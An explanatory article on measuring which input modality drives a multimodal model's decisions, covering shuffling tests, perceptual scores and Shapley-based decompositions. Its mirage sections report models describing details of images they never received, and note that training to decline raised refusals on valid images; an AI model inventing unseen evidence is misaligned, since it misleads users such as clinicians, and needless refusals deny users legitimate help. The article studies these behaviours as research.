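# How to tell which input modality or feature stream drives a multimodal model's decision

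## What it means for an input stream to drive a decision

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, such as an image and text, or a video and its soundtrack, and computes a single output from them. Each kind of input with its own format is a modality. The output may depend on all the modalities together or almost entirely on one, and the output alone does not show which.

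*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that receives a chest X-ray and its written report. The classifier predicts pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) because of a tube visible in the X-ray, even though the report rules that diagnosis out. When the tube is edited out, it predicts pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) instead. The researchers' method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, assigns 86.8% of the effect to the image, 12% to the text and the remainder to the two in combination. They present this case as an illustration; the X-ray shortcut whose effect they measured was a hospital marker they had added to the images.

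A chest drain is a common treatment for pneumothorax, so the two tend to occur together in hospital data, and a classifier that responds to drains can score well without its overall accuracy revealing the problem. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a real image-only model. In their test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain are untreated and in the most danger. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap, 0.85 against 0.77. Comparing subgroups doesn't quite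 prove that the model relies on the drain itself, since cases with a drain may be easier to spot for other reasons. Erasing the drains and running the model again would be a more direct test.

### From several inputs to one output

A network cannot add pixels to words. An encoder, a neural network specialised for one modality, first turns each input into numbers: either one long vector or a sequence of shorter ones, known as tokens, each of which stands for a patch of the image or a fragment of text. Models then differ in where the streams meet. (A stream is any separable channel of information, either a whole modality or a kind of feature within one, such as motion in a video.)

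In late fusion every stream has its own classifier, and a last step combines their verdicts. In early fusion the features come together first and a single classifier handles them all. *Employing Multimodal Machine Learning for Stress Detection* (2023) gives the two as formulas:

$$\text{late: } p = F(h_1(v_1), \dots, h_m(v_m)) \qquad\qquad \text{early: } p = h(v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

Here $v_i$ denotes the features of modality $i$, $h_i$ a model of that modality alone, and $F$ the rule that combines the models' predictions. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) notes that $F$ can be as simple as a vote or an average, but that this approach, late fusion, ignores low-level interactions between the modalities.

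With late fusion, it is easy to tell which stream drove the decision, because each stream produces its own verdict. If $F$ is an average, one can look at the verdicts that went into it. An early-fusion model never forms separate verdicts. For example, *VQA* (2015) introduced a large dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. Its best model encoded the image and the question in separate channels, multiplied the two vectors element by element, and classified the result into one of 1,000 answers. The product cannot be split into a part that comes from the image and a part that comes from the question.

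Many newer systems start from a language model and attach an image encoder through an adapter, or connector, which turns $n$ visual features into $m$ visual tokens. The simplest adapter is one linear layer or a small network, with $m = n$ (*Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding*, 2025). The language model processes the visual tokens and text tokens as one sequence (*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, 2024). Audio can enter the same way, through an audio encoder. Each layer of the language model mixes information across tokens, so after a few layers the vector at a word's position may carry content from the picture.

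Researchers use "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently, sometimes giving the same design opposite names. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, joins an image encoder to a language model through a linear layer and calls this late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes LLaVA, a well-known model with the same design, as early fusion. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve "early fusion" for models with no image encoder, while in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) the terms refer to when image data enters training. The older sense is the useful one for attribution, because it distinguishes models that make a separate decision for each modality from those that don't.

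### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

In a language model the possible answers are the possible next tokens, for instance the letters of a multiple-choice question. The log-odds of an answer compare it with all its competitors at once:

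$$\ell_y = \log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = z_y - \log\sum_{c \neq y} e^{z_c}$$

If the logits are 3 for pneumothorax, 1 for pleural effusion and 0 for a normal film, the probability of pneumothorax is 0.84 and its log-odds are 1.69. Adding 10 to all three logits changes neither number, so a single logit means little without the others.

Attribution methods often work in log-odds because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point, but it increases the odds tenfold and the log-odds by 2.3. The same rise in probability starting from 0.5 increases the log-odds by only about 0.04. A stream that makes an already confident model more confident may therefore have a large effect in log-odds but a small one in probability.

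### Four questions in one

"Which stream drives the model?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Whether a stream drives a decision can be a question about the data, namely how well anyone could predict the answer from that stream alone. One direct way to measure this is to train a model on only that stream. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) instead gave existing models the right question with a random picture, or the right picture with a random question, across 23 benchmarks. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the models scored 34.94 points above the random baseline with the wrong picture. Such a score depends on the models as well as the data, so they took a majority vote of three models to reduce the models' influence.

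A second meaning concerns what the model encodes, that is, what someone could read from its internal state. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. The last probe detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.839, so the encoder holds information about the condition. But the probe is a new classifier with its own weights, and its success doesn't show whether MedCLIP's own outputs use that information. A good score also doesn't rule out shortcuts. The AUC was only slightly higher on films with drains (0.840) than on films without them (0.812), but some of the drain labels were unreliable, because three of five images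 the researchers inspected contained a drain despite a "no drain" label.

A model uses information, rather than merely encoding it, only if changing the information changes the output. The model's reliance on a stream is how much the output changes when the stream's content changes, and the average of this over many examples answers the third question. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) compared two such models' responses to full inputs with their responses when an average image or an average question replaced the real one. Supplying the real question changed about 40% more responses than supplying the real image.

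An average still leaves the fourth question, what decided this one prediction, which only a test on that particular input can answer.

An invented classifier shows how far apart the answers can lie. Let its log-odds for pneumothorax be

$$\ell = 3r + 0.5m + 6t$$

where $r$ is +1 if the report affirms the diagnosis and −1 if it denies it, $m$ is +1 if the film shows the edge of a collapsed lung and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ is 1 if there is a tube in the film and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the lung edge is always a correct guide, that reports are correct nine times in ten, and that 2% of films contain a tube. The data then favour the film, since a model that read the lung edge would never err. Probes, let us say, recover all three cues from the internal state, and the patient's sex as well, which plays no part in the score. On average the classifier uses the report: without a tube the sign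 of $\ell$ always follows $r$, because 3 outweighs 0.5. Now a patient arrives with a tube, no lung edge and a report that denies the diagnosis. The log-odds are −3 − 0.5 + 6 = 2.5, a probability of 0.92, and what decided the case is the tube.

### Compared with what?

The claim that the film drove this prediction is counterfactual. It means that the output would have been different with a different film, so it is incomplete until that other film is specified. Whatever replaces the original is the reference input, and the invented patient shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

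| Replacement | New log-odds | Original minus new |
|---|---|---|
| Same film without the tube | −3.5 | +6 |
| Blank film ($m = 0$, $t = 0$) | −3 | +5.5 |
| Another film with a tube and no lung edge | 2.5 | 0 |
| Report that affirms the diagnosis | 8.5 | −6 |
| Another report that denies it | 2.5 | 0 |

The image appears to have no effect when compared with another film that shows a tube, but it determines the decision when compared with the same film without the tube. The result also depends on which outcome the investigator records. Judged by size alone, the tube and the report each change the score by 6, even though the report was lowering the score and only a change to the film can reverse the diagnosis.

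None of these references is correct in general. Madaan and colleagues prefer real inputs from other examples to blanks, because a blank picture is unlike the model's normal inputs and may make it behave erratically. But a swapped picture differs from the original in many ways, so it can show that the picture mattered without showing which feature of it mattered. A minimal edit is better for identifying that feature. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) had people change clip-art scenes as little as possible to flip the answer to a yes/no question, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. They thought this was nearly impossible to do with photographs at the time.

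### Reliance and error

A model that relies almost entirely on one stream is not necessarily making a mistake. If a chest X-ray plainly shows a collapsed lung and the report is about a broken rib, the model should base its decision on the X-ray. Hasić and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, noting that the image's dominance does not show that the model relies on it improperly and that balance between the modalities is not a goal in itself.

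A model can often answer correctly even when it ignores the picture. Agrawal and colleagues looked at questions for which a model gave the same answer to just over half of the images. The strongest of their three models was 73% accurate on those questions, against 60.36% overall. Repeating an answer worked because of how the questions and images were paired in the dataset. For example, people had asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow on the ground, so "snow" was a safe answer to any of them. The researchers concluded that such behaviour was "in some sense 'correct'" given the training data.

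So to say that a model is wrong to rely on an input, we need a judgement from outside the model about which evidence should count and whether the association will hold where the model will be used. The chest drain fails both tests because it is present only after someone has found and treated the condition.

### Language priors in visual question answering

Much of the early work on this problem came from visual question answering, where models did well on the question alone. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), a model that ignored the pictures scored 32.32% on a reduced version of the DAQUAR dataset, against 34.68% for the best model with pictures. On the much larger dataset of *VQA*, the corresponding figures were 50.39% and 57.75%, while people who answered without the picture scored about 41%. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) listed some of the regularities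 behind such scores. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and always answering "yes" scored 87% on those that began "Do you see a". Zhang and colleagues had already balanced yes/no questions with paired clip-art scenes, and Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one for which the answer would be different. A question-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.21% to 41.40% on the balanced set, and the strongest full model fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. However, answers in the training and test sets still had similar distributions, so patterns learned from the training answers still helped on the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged the data so that the usual answers to each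 type of question differed between training and test. The same full model then scored 36.33%, down from 59.71% on the ordinary split. Later benchmarks have often had the opposite problem. Madaan and colleagues found that many sets designed to prevent text-only answering now permit image-only answering. On one of these, MMBench, models given the right picture and the wrong question beat the random baseline by 41 points.

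## Removing, blanking or swapping one input

The simplest test of whether a model relies on an input stream requires no access to the model's internals. An investigator runs the trained model on a set of examples and records its answers, then replaces one stream with a reference input in every example and runs the model again, keeping the weights and other streams the same. The difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of that stream relative to that replacement.

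Most studies measure the difference as lost accuracy, which misses every case where the model goes from one wrong answer to another. Counting changed answers includes those cases, and measuring the change in log-odds also shows when a model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. These measures can give different results. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for images and text, on four medical benchmarks. The version trained by reinforcement learning on images and text was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but only 39.8% of its answers changed when it received another example's image, compared with 48.2% for the original model. Even a model that always read the image correctly would change well under 100% of its answers, because on yes/no questions with balanced answers, about half of the swaps would leave the correct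 answer the same.

### The perceptual score

The perceptual score of a modality is the accuracy a model loses when an investigator shuffles that modality across the test set, so that each question, for instance, comes with a picture from some other example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, defined it as

$$P(M) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{M}, x^{\text{rest}})=y\big] - \mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j^{M}, x^{\text{rest}})=y\big]\Big]$$

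Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the right answer, $x^M$ is the content of modality $M$ in an example, and $x^{\text{rest}}$ is everything else in that example. The replacement $x_j^M$ comes from a randomly drawn example $j$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. With $Z = 1$, the score is the accuracy lost. The researchers averaged over five shuffles per example.

On VQAv2, the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues, a transformer called LXMERT scored 68.97% with the right inputs, 36.46% with shuffled pictures and 27.41% with shuffled questions, losses of 32.51 and 41.56 points. Dividing by the constant $Z$ puts these losses on a common scale. One version of $Z$ is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer (31.42% here), which makes the picture's score 32.51/68.58, or 0.47. The other version is the model's own accuracy,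 which also gives 0.47. The choice of version can reverse a ranking. LMH, a model designed to rely less on the usual answers to a question, lost only 26.43 points with shuffled pictures, so its picture score is lower than LXMERT's under the first version. Under the second, the loss is divided by LMH's lower accuracy of 54.33%, which gives 0.49, slightly above LXMERT's.

A low score can point to a flaw that isn't visible in a model's accuracy. Gat and colleagues examined models on the rearranged dataset of Agrawal and colleagues, where the usual answers differ between training and test. The most accurate was CSS, which trains on extra examples with parts of the image or question masked. It answered 83.11% of yes/no questions correctly with the right pictures and 82.52% with shuffled ones. The researchers suspected that the extra examples had only changed the mix of answers in training. When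 they trained LMH on the CSS samples without altering any image or question, its overall accuracy was 57.54%, compared with 57.89% for CSS.

The score of one modality also depends on the state of the others. For a model that counts people in a crowd from a picture and a sound recording, shuffling the sound cost 3.83 points when the pictures were sharp and 9.93 when they were poor. (The points here come from a measure of percentage error.)

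The score can be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, it can be negative, which means the model does better with a random input than with the right one. Cohere Labs found this in a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by reinforcement learning on text alone, which scored 56% on questions about pathology slides with the right slides and 65% with shuffled ones. Second, a random swap sometimes brings in an example with the same answer. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes push the result in opposite directions and can cancel in the average, and it proposes scoring the two kinds separately.

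### Choosing the replacement

Shuffling is one choice among several, and each replacement removes something different.

| In place of the image | What the change measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Effect of supplying any image at all | The model may report that the image is missing, or answer as if there were one |
| Blank image | Effect of everything visible in the image | Blank images are rare in training, and a refusal counts as an error |
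| Noise | The same, with the image encoder still active | The encoder may turn noise into arbitrary features |
| Unrelated image, such as a street scene for a question about an X-ray | Effect of the subject and of the details together | The mismatch is itself a cue |
| Image of the right kind from another case | Effect of the details of this case | The new image may support the same answer, or a definite wrong one |

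All of these methods give the model somewhat unfamiliar inputs. Shuffling keeps each image and each question normal but creates pairs that rarely occur, such as a question about the liver with a chest X-ray. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the training loss is the same however the model handles them. Its response to a blank image therefore depends on how it happens to generalise.

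A wrong picture can mislead a model as well as withhold information. Madaan and colleagues found that accuracy on counting questions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, was 74% with the right inputs, 22% with both inputs shuffled, and 4% with the right question and the wrong picture. In the last case, the models probably counted the objects in the wrong picture, so the 4% doesn't measure how well they can answer from the text alone.

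### Shuffling across 23 benchmarks

The broadest application of the shuffling test is the 23-benchmark study by Madaan and colleagues. They took the majority vote of three models, the 8-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Cambrian-1, a family of open models. The table gives the vote's accuracy, in per cent, on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Both inputs right | Wrong picture | Wrong question | Both wrong |
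|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is a given object in the photograph?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| MMMU (university-level problems) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general abilities) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |

The models need both inputs on POPE because it pairs the same image with both "yes" and "no" questions. Of the other benchmarks, only MME, COCO and V\* required both inputs overall. On AI2D, the wrong picture lowered scores by 16 points and the wrong question by 47, while on MMBench the wrong picture lowered scores more than the wrong question did.

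In the study's illustrations, the wrong question still comes with the answer options for the right one. If the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory" and the picture shows two animals, a model can work out what the question must have been. So the 70% on MMBench measures how often a model can answer from the picture and the options together, rather than from the picture alone.

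Larger models did not rely less on single inputs. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 42% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 49% for the 34-billion-parameter model. Accuracy with the wrong picture also rose by 7 points, from 35% to 42%, so the gain did not measurably depend on the picture. Newer models showed the same pattern on MMBench, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL of late 2025 scored 88% with the right question and 75% with a wrong one.

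Benchmark averages also hide differences between types of question. The models seemed to need both inputs on COCO as a whole, but on its questions about the relative location of objects they scored 54% with the wrong picture, compared with 32% with both inputs shuffled.

### Answers about images that aren't there

Models often answer as though they can see an image even when it is left out altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) put 200 questions about images to several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any image. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models did neither in more than 60% of cases and described visual details as though they had an image, which the researchers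 call a mirage. Asked what tissue a non-existent slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. When the models were given a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the mirage rate rose to 90–100% for most of them.

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, then divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. This ratio, which they call the mirage score, averaged 70–80% per model and ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks. It doesn't correct for guessing. A model that gets 80% on yes/no questions with the images and 50% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 62.5%, so the lower values in that range may largely reflect guessing.

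In a more informative experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the instructions stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Accuracy without the image therefore depends on the prompt as well as the question, and a test that asks the model to guess can underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone. A model trained to answer without images can do better still. The researchers trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

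Asadi and colleagues also proposed cleaning a benchmark by dropping every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5.1 with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of this drop is a selection effect. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so the procedure removes many questions by luck alone. The remaining set has a higher share of questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may be why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from blind guessing. They warn against reading the new accuracies as absolute, and offer them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

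In June, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 14 models and four conditions: the matching image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from a different domain, and a black image. It defines the mirage rate as the share of all inputs that the model answers even though the image doesn't match. The rate ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Three quarters of the inputs had a wrong or black image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. As a share of those inputs alone, the range is 76% to 100%, so the models at the top answered every one.

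### Teaching models to decline

The choice of replacement matters because a model can respond differently to different kinds of missing evidence. The clearest evidence for this comes from the October 2026 work by Ahmed and colleagues, who trained ten open models to decline when the image doesn't support the question. In the main stage, they showed the models each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The target response to the last three was a refusal. An automated judge compared each response with a caption of the image the model had received, and counted a mirage if the response treated that image as the one the question was about.

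Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of wrong images from another domain. After training, the figures were 0.4%, 24.4% and 3.5%. Blanks went from the hardest case to the easiest, and same-domain images became the hardest. The order after training was the same in all 15 training runs on the ten models. This order makes sense because a model can recognise a blank without reading the question, but can tell only from the details that a chest X-ray belongs to somebody else. People found the same-domain cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blanks.

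A model could learn to decline one kind of bad input without learning to decline the others. A version trained only on proper and blank images declined every blank but produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images of either kind, far more than the untrained model. Testing that version with blanks alone would wrongly suggest that it never answers without evidence.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because only about 60% of the responses that the judge labeled as mirages were mirages according to human labels, although it missed few. The training also increased refusals on good images from 2.6% to 14.8% on average.

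This matters for attribution mainly because a model that has learned to decline will score close to zero on blank images, so the "accuracy lost" to blanking will be nearly its whole accuracy. That loss reflects how the model responds to blanks, and it would be just as large if the model answered entirely from the question when given a proper image. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, the trained Qwen model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference well within sampling error.

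### What a correct answer without the image shows

Let $f(v, q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ with image $v$, and $f(\varnothing, q)$ its answer with no image. If $f(\varnothing, q)$ is correct, this model can answer the question without the image, at least with this prompt. When $f(v, q) = f(\varnothing, q)$, the model may be ignoring images, or it may be reading this image and finding the answer it would otherwise have guessed. Swapping in an image that supports a different answer distinguishes the two cases. If the model's answer changes to match the new image, the model uses images for this question, even if it also answers well without them.

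Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. Elsewhere, they suggest that a system whose responses barely change without the image is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image, but that doesn't follow for a single case.

In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues examined models' internal states to investigate whether a model can produce a mirage even when it is given the image. They couldn't observe this directly, so they labelled responses by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. They called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received opposite labels, so that the question's wording wouldn't reveal the label. Linear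 probes on the main internal state of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, recovered the label with 57–75% accuracy (chance was 50%). A simple classifier given only the text of the responses reached 45–67%, and in one comparison it scored only about a point below the probe.

Probes that received the difference between the internal states with and without the image did much better, up to 97.4%. However, the label came from comparing those two runs, so these probes had a considerable advantage. The researchers hypothesize that some mirages are answers taken straight from patterns in the text, and others are answers based on a false image that the model forms internally. They describe their evidence as correlational. Their label also has the ambiguity described above, because a model that read the image and gave the same answer it had guessed without it would count as mirage-like.

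### When either input is enough

The same ambiguity undermines any removal test when two inputs carry the same evidence, as a chest X-ray and its report often do. For example, a model's score for the right diagnosis might be 4 with both inputs, stay at 4 when either one is removed, and fall to 0 only when both are removed.

| | Report absent | Report present |
|---|---|---|
| **X-ray absent** | 0 | 4 |
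| **X-ray present** | 4 | 4 |

Removing the X-ray from the full input leaves the score at 4, and so does removing the report. An investigator who ran only these two tests would conclude that the model relies on neither input, although either one is enough for the full score and removing both lowers it to 0. Adding each input separately to an empty case overstates their combined effect. Each raises the score by 4, for a total of 8, but the score with both is only 4.

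The opposite error occurs when a model needs inputs together. On POPE, the wrong picture lowered scores by 34 points and the wrong question by 40. These losses total 74 points, but the models started only 40 points above chance. The losses from removing one input at a time are therefore not each input's share of the model's performance, and they need not add up to the total.

Gat and colleagues found a likely case of redundancy in visual dialogue, where a model answers a series of questions about a picture and also receives a caption and the earlier conversation. Shuffling the captions changed one model's ranking score by 0.00. They suggested that the captions were redundant, but the score would also have stayed the same if the model had never learned to use captions.

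Running all four combinations exposes the problem, because the score of 0 with neither input shows that the two inputs matter jointly. Shapley methods, which average an input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be added, would give the X-ray and the report 2 points each. But the table doesn't show which input the model used when it had both. One model might read the X-ray whenever there is one and use the report only if the X-ray is missing. Another might do the opposite, and a third might read both and cap the score at 4. All three would produce the same table. They would give different results only if the X-ray and the report disagreed, or if someone intervened on the paths inside the network.

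## Dividing a prediction into image, text and interaction effects

Four runs of a model are enough to divide one prediction into the effects of the image, the text and their interaction. The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns jointly. Here the players are the image and the text, and their earnings are the model's score for its answer, usually in log-odds. To leave a player out, the investigator replaces it with a reference input.

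### Main effects and the interaction

Let $v(\varnothing)$ be the score when reference inputs replace both the image and the text, $v(I)$ the score with only the original image, $v(T)$ the score with only the original text, and $v(I,T)$ the score with both originals. The main effect of a modality is the change in score when the investigator restores that modality alone:

$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing) \qquad\qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$$

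If the two effects simply added up, the score with both originals would be $v(\varnothing)+\Phi_I+\Phi_T$. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and that sum:

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing)$$

The three effects therefore always total $v(I,T)-v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between the original input and the reference.

Suppose a classifier's log-odds for pneumothorax are −2 with neither the X-ray nor the report, 1 with only the X-ray, 0 with only the report, and 4 with both. The main effect of the X-ray is 3 and that of the report is 2. Adding these effects to −2 gives 3, but the log-odds with both inputs are 4, so the interaction effect is 1.

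Shapley values divide the same total between the X-ray and the report, with no separate term for the interaction. Each input's value is the average of what it adds over the possible orders of adding the inputs. The X-ray adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after the report, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The report adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the X-ray, so its value is 2.5. Each value equals the input's main effect plus half the interaction.

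For the redundant X-ray and report described earlier, with scores of 0, 4, 4 and 4, the main effects are 4 and 4 and the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. The −4 corrects for counting the same gain twice. The Shapley values of 2 and 2 don't show this interaction, since two unrelated inputs worth 2 each would receive the same values. But a negative interaction doesn't prove that the inputs carry the same evidence, because a model that caps its score at 4 would produce the same numbers from two independent findings.

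*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) formalizes this way of keeping the interaction separate. For two modalities, its index consists of the three effects above. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, reports the interaction alongside the ordinary Shapley values. In the first example, these terms add up to 3.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 7, although the score rose by only 6. Adding a third modality, such as sound, raises the number of combinations from four to eight and makes a three-way interaction possible. If the analysis stops at pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index divides a pure three-way interaction equally among the three pairs.

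### Does accuracy depend on interactions?

A model that can combine image and text in complicated ways may not do so. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). It replaces the model's scores with those of the closest additive model, one whose score is the sum of an image score and a text score. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need interactions to achieve it. For a test set of $N$ images $x_i$ with their texts $t_i$, the new scores are

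$$\hat f(x_i,t_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(x_i,t_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(x_j,t_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(x_j,t_k)$$

The additive approximation adds the image's average score across all texts to the text's average score across all images, then subtracts the average over all pairs. Hessel and Lee proved that no additive model approximates the original model with lower squared error across all $N^2$ pairs.

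The pneumothorax example can serve as a test set of two patients if we treat the reference film and report as the second patient's. The X-ray's average score is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, the report's is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the average over all four scores is 0.75. EMAP therefore replaces the original score of 4 with 2.5 + 2 − 0.75 = 3.75, which does not change the diagnosis.

EMAP greatly lowers accuracy on tasks that require both inputs. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQAv2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another set of questions about images. Hessel and Lee also tried seven tasks based on social-media posts, where nobody had balanced the data to make both inputs necessary. On one set of tweets labelled for sentiment, a linear model that adds image and text scores was 76.1% accurate and the best interactive model was 80.9% accurate. The interactive model was still 80.7% accurate under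 EMAP, so nearly all of its advantage must have come from handling each modality better on its own. EMAP made almost no difference on five of the other tasks and lowered the score by 2.4 points on the remaining one.

EMAP doesn't identify which modality drove a decision, and a model can keep its accuracy under EMAP even when its inputs interact. For example, a rule might give a diagnosis only if the film shows one sign and the report mentions another. The two inputs interact, but an additive score with a threshold reproduces the rule perfectly. Hessel and Lee found that when each modality holds one yes/no fact, additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible logical rules. With three facts in each, they sampled more than 5 million random rules and found none that an additive model could fit.

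### Adding up words and patches

MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) was designed to measure each modality's share of a single prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Parcalabescu and Frank objected to accuracy-based scores partly because they can mislead in caption matching, where a model judges whether a picture and a sentence belong together. If a picture of a dog comes with a sentence about a cat, a model that compares them properly answers "no match". It will usually give the same correct answer after a random swap of the picture, so accuracy doesn't drop even though the model used the picture.

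MM-SHAP treats every word token and every image patch as a player. It estimates each one's Shapley value $\phi_j$ by masking random combinations, then adds up the absolute values within each modality. The share of the text is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest. There is no interaction term. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, criticise popular heat maps of image-text encoders for the same omission.

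Parcalabescu and Frank applied the method to six models: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. On visual question answering (VQAv2), the text share was 51.5% for LXMERT and 66.7% for the ALBEF version trained on that task. On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can detect one altered phrase in a caption, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF versions. These results contradicted the then-common idea that all such models rely more on the same modality.

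They also concluded from the 41.9% that LXMERT prefers images. They said this disagreed with Gat and colleagues, whose shuffling test had shown larger losses from shuffling the question. But the 41.9% comes from captions, while the shuffling result comes from visual question answering, where MM-SHAP rated LXMERT as balanced, so at least part of the disagreement is due to the different tasks.

MM-SHAP scores hardly changed even when accuracy did. In VALSE's counting tests, LXMERT's accuracy at ranking the true caption above the altered one fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the altered captions used small numbers, which models may favour because they are common, but its text share only went from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank took such stability as a sign that MM-SHAP measures reliance independently of success. But a measure that stays near one half whatever the model does would look equally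 stable, and these experiments included no model whose true reliance was known.

### The interaction as a share of the whole

InterSHAP expresses the interaction as a percentage of everything the inputs do. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, define it for any number of modalities. With two, it reduces to

$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{|\bar\Phi_{IT}|}{|\bar\Phi_I| + |\bar\Phi_T| + |\bar\Phi_{IT}|}$$

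where the bars denote averages over a dataset. There is also a version for single predictions. Effects of 3, 2 and 1 give an interaction share of 1/6, or 17%. As reference inputs, Wenderoth and colleagues use the corresponding modality from other training examples and average over several of them.

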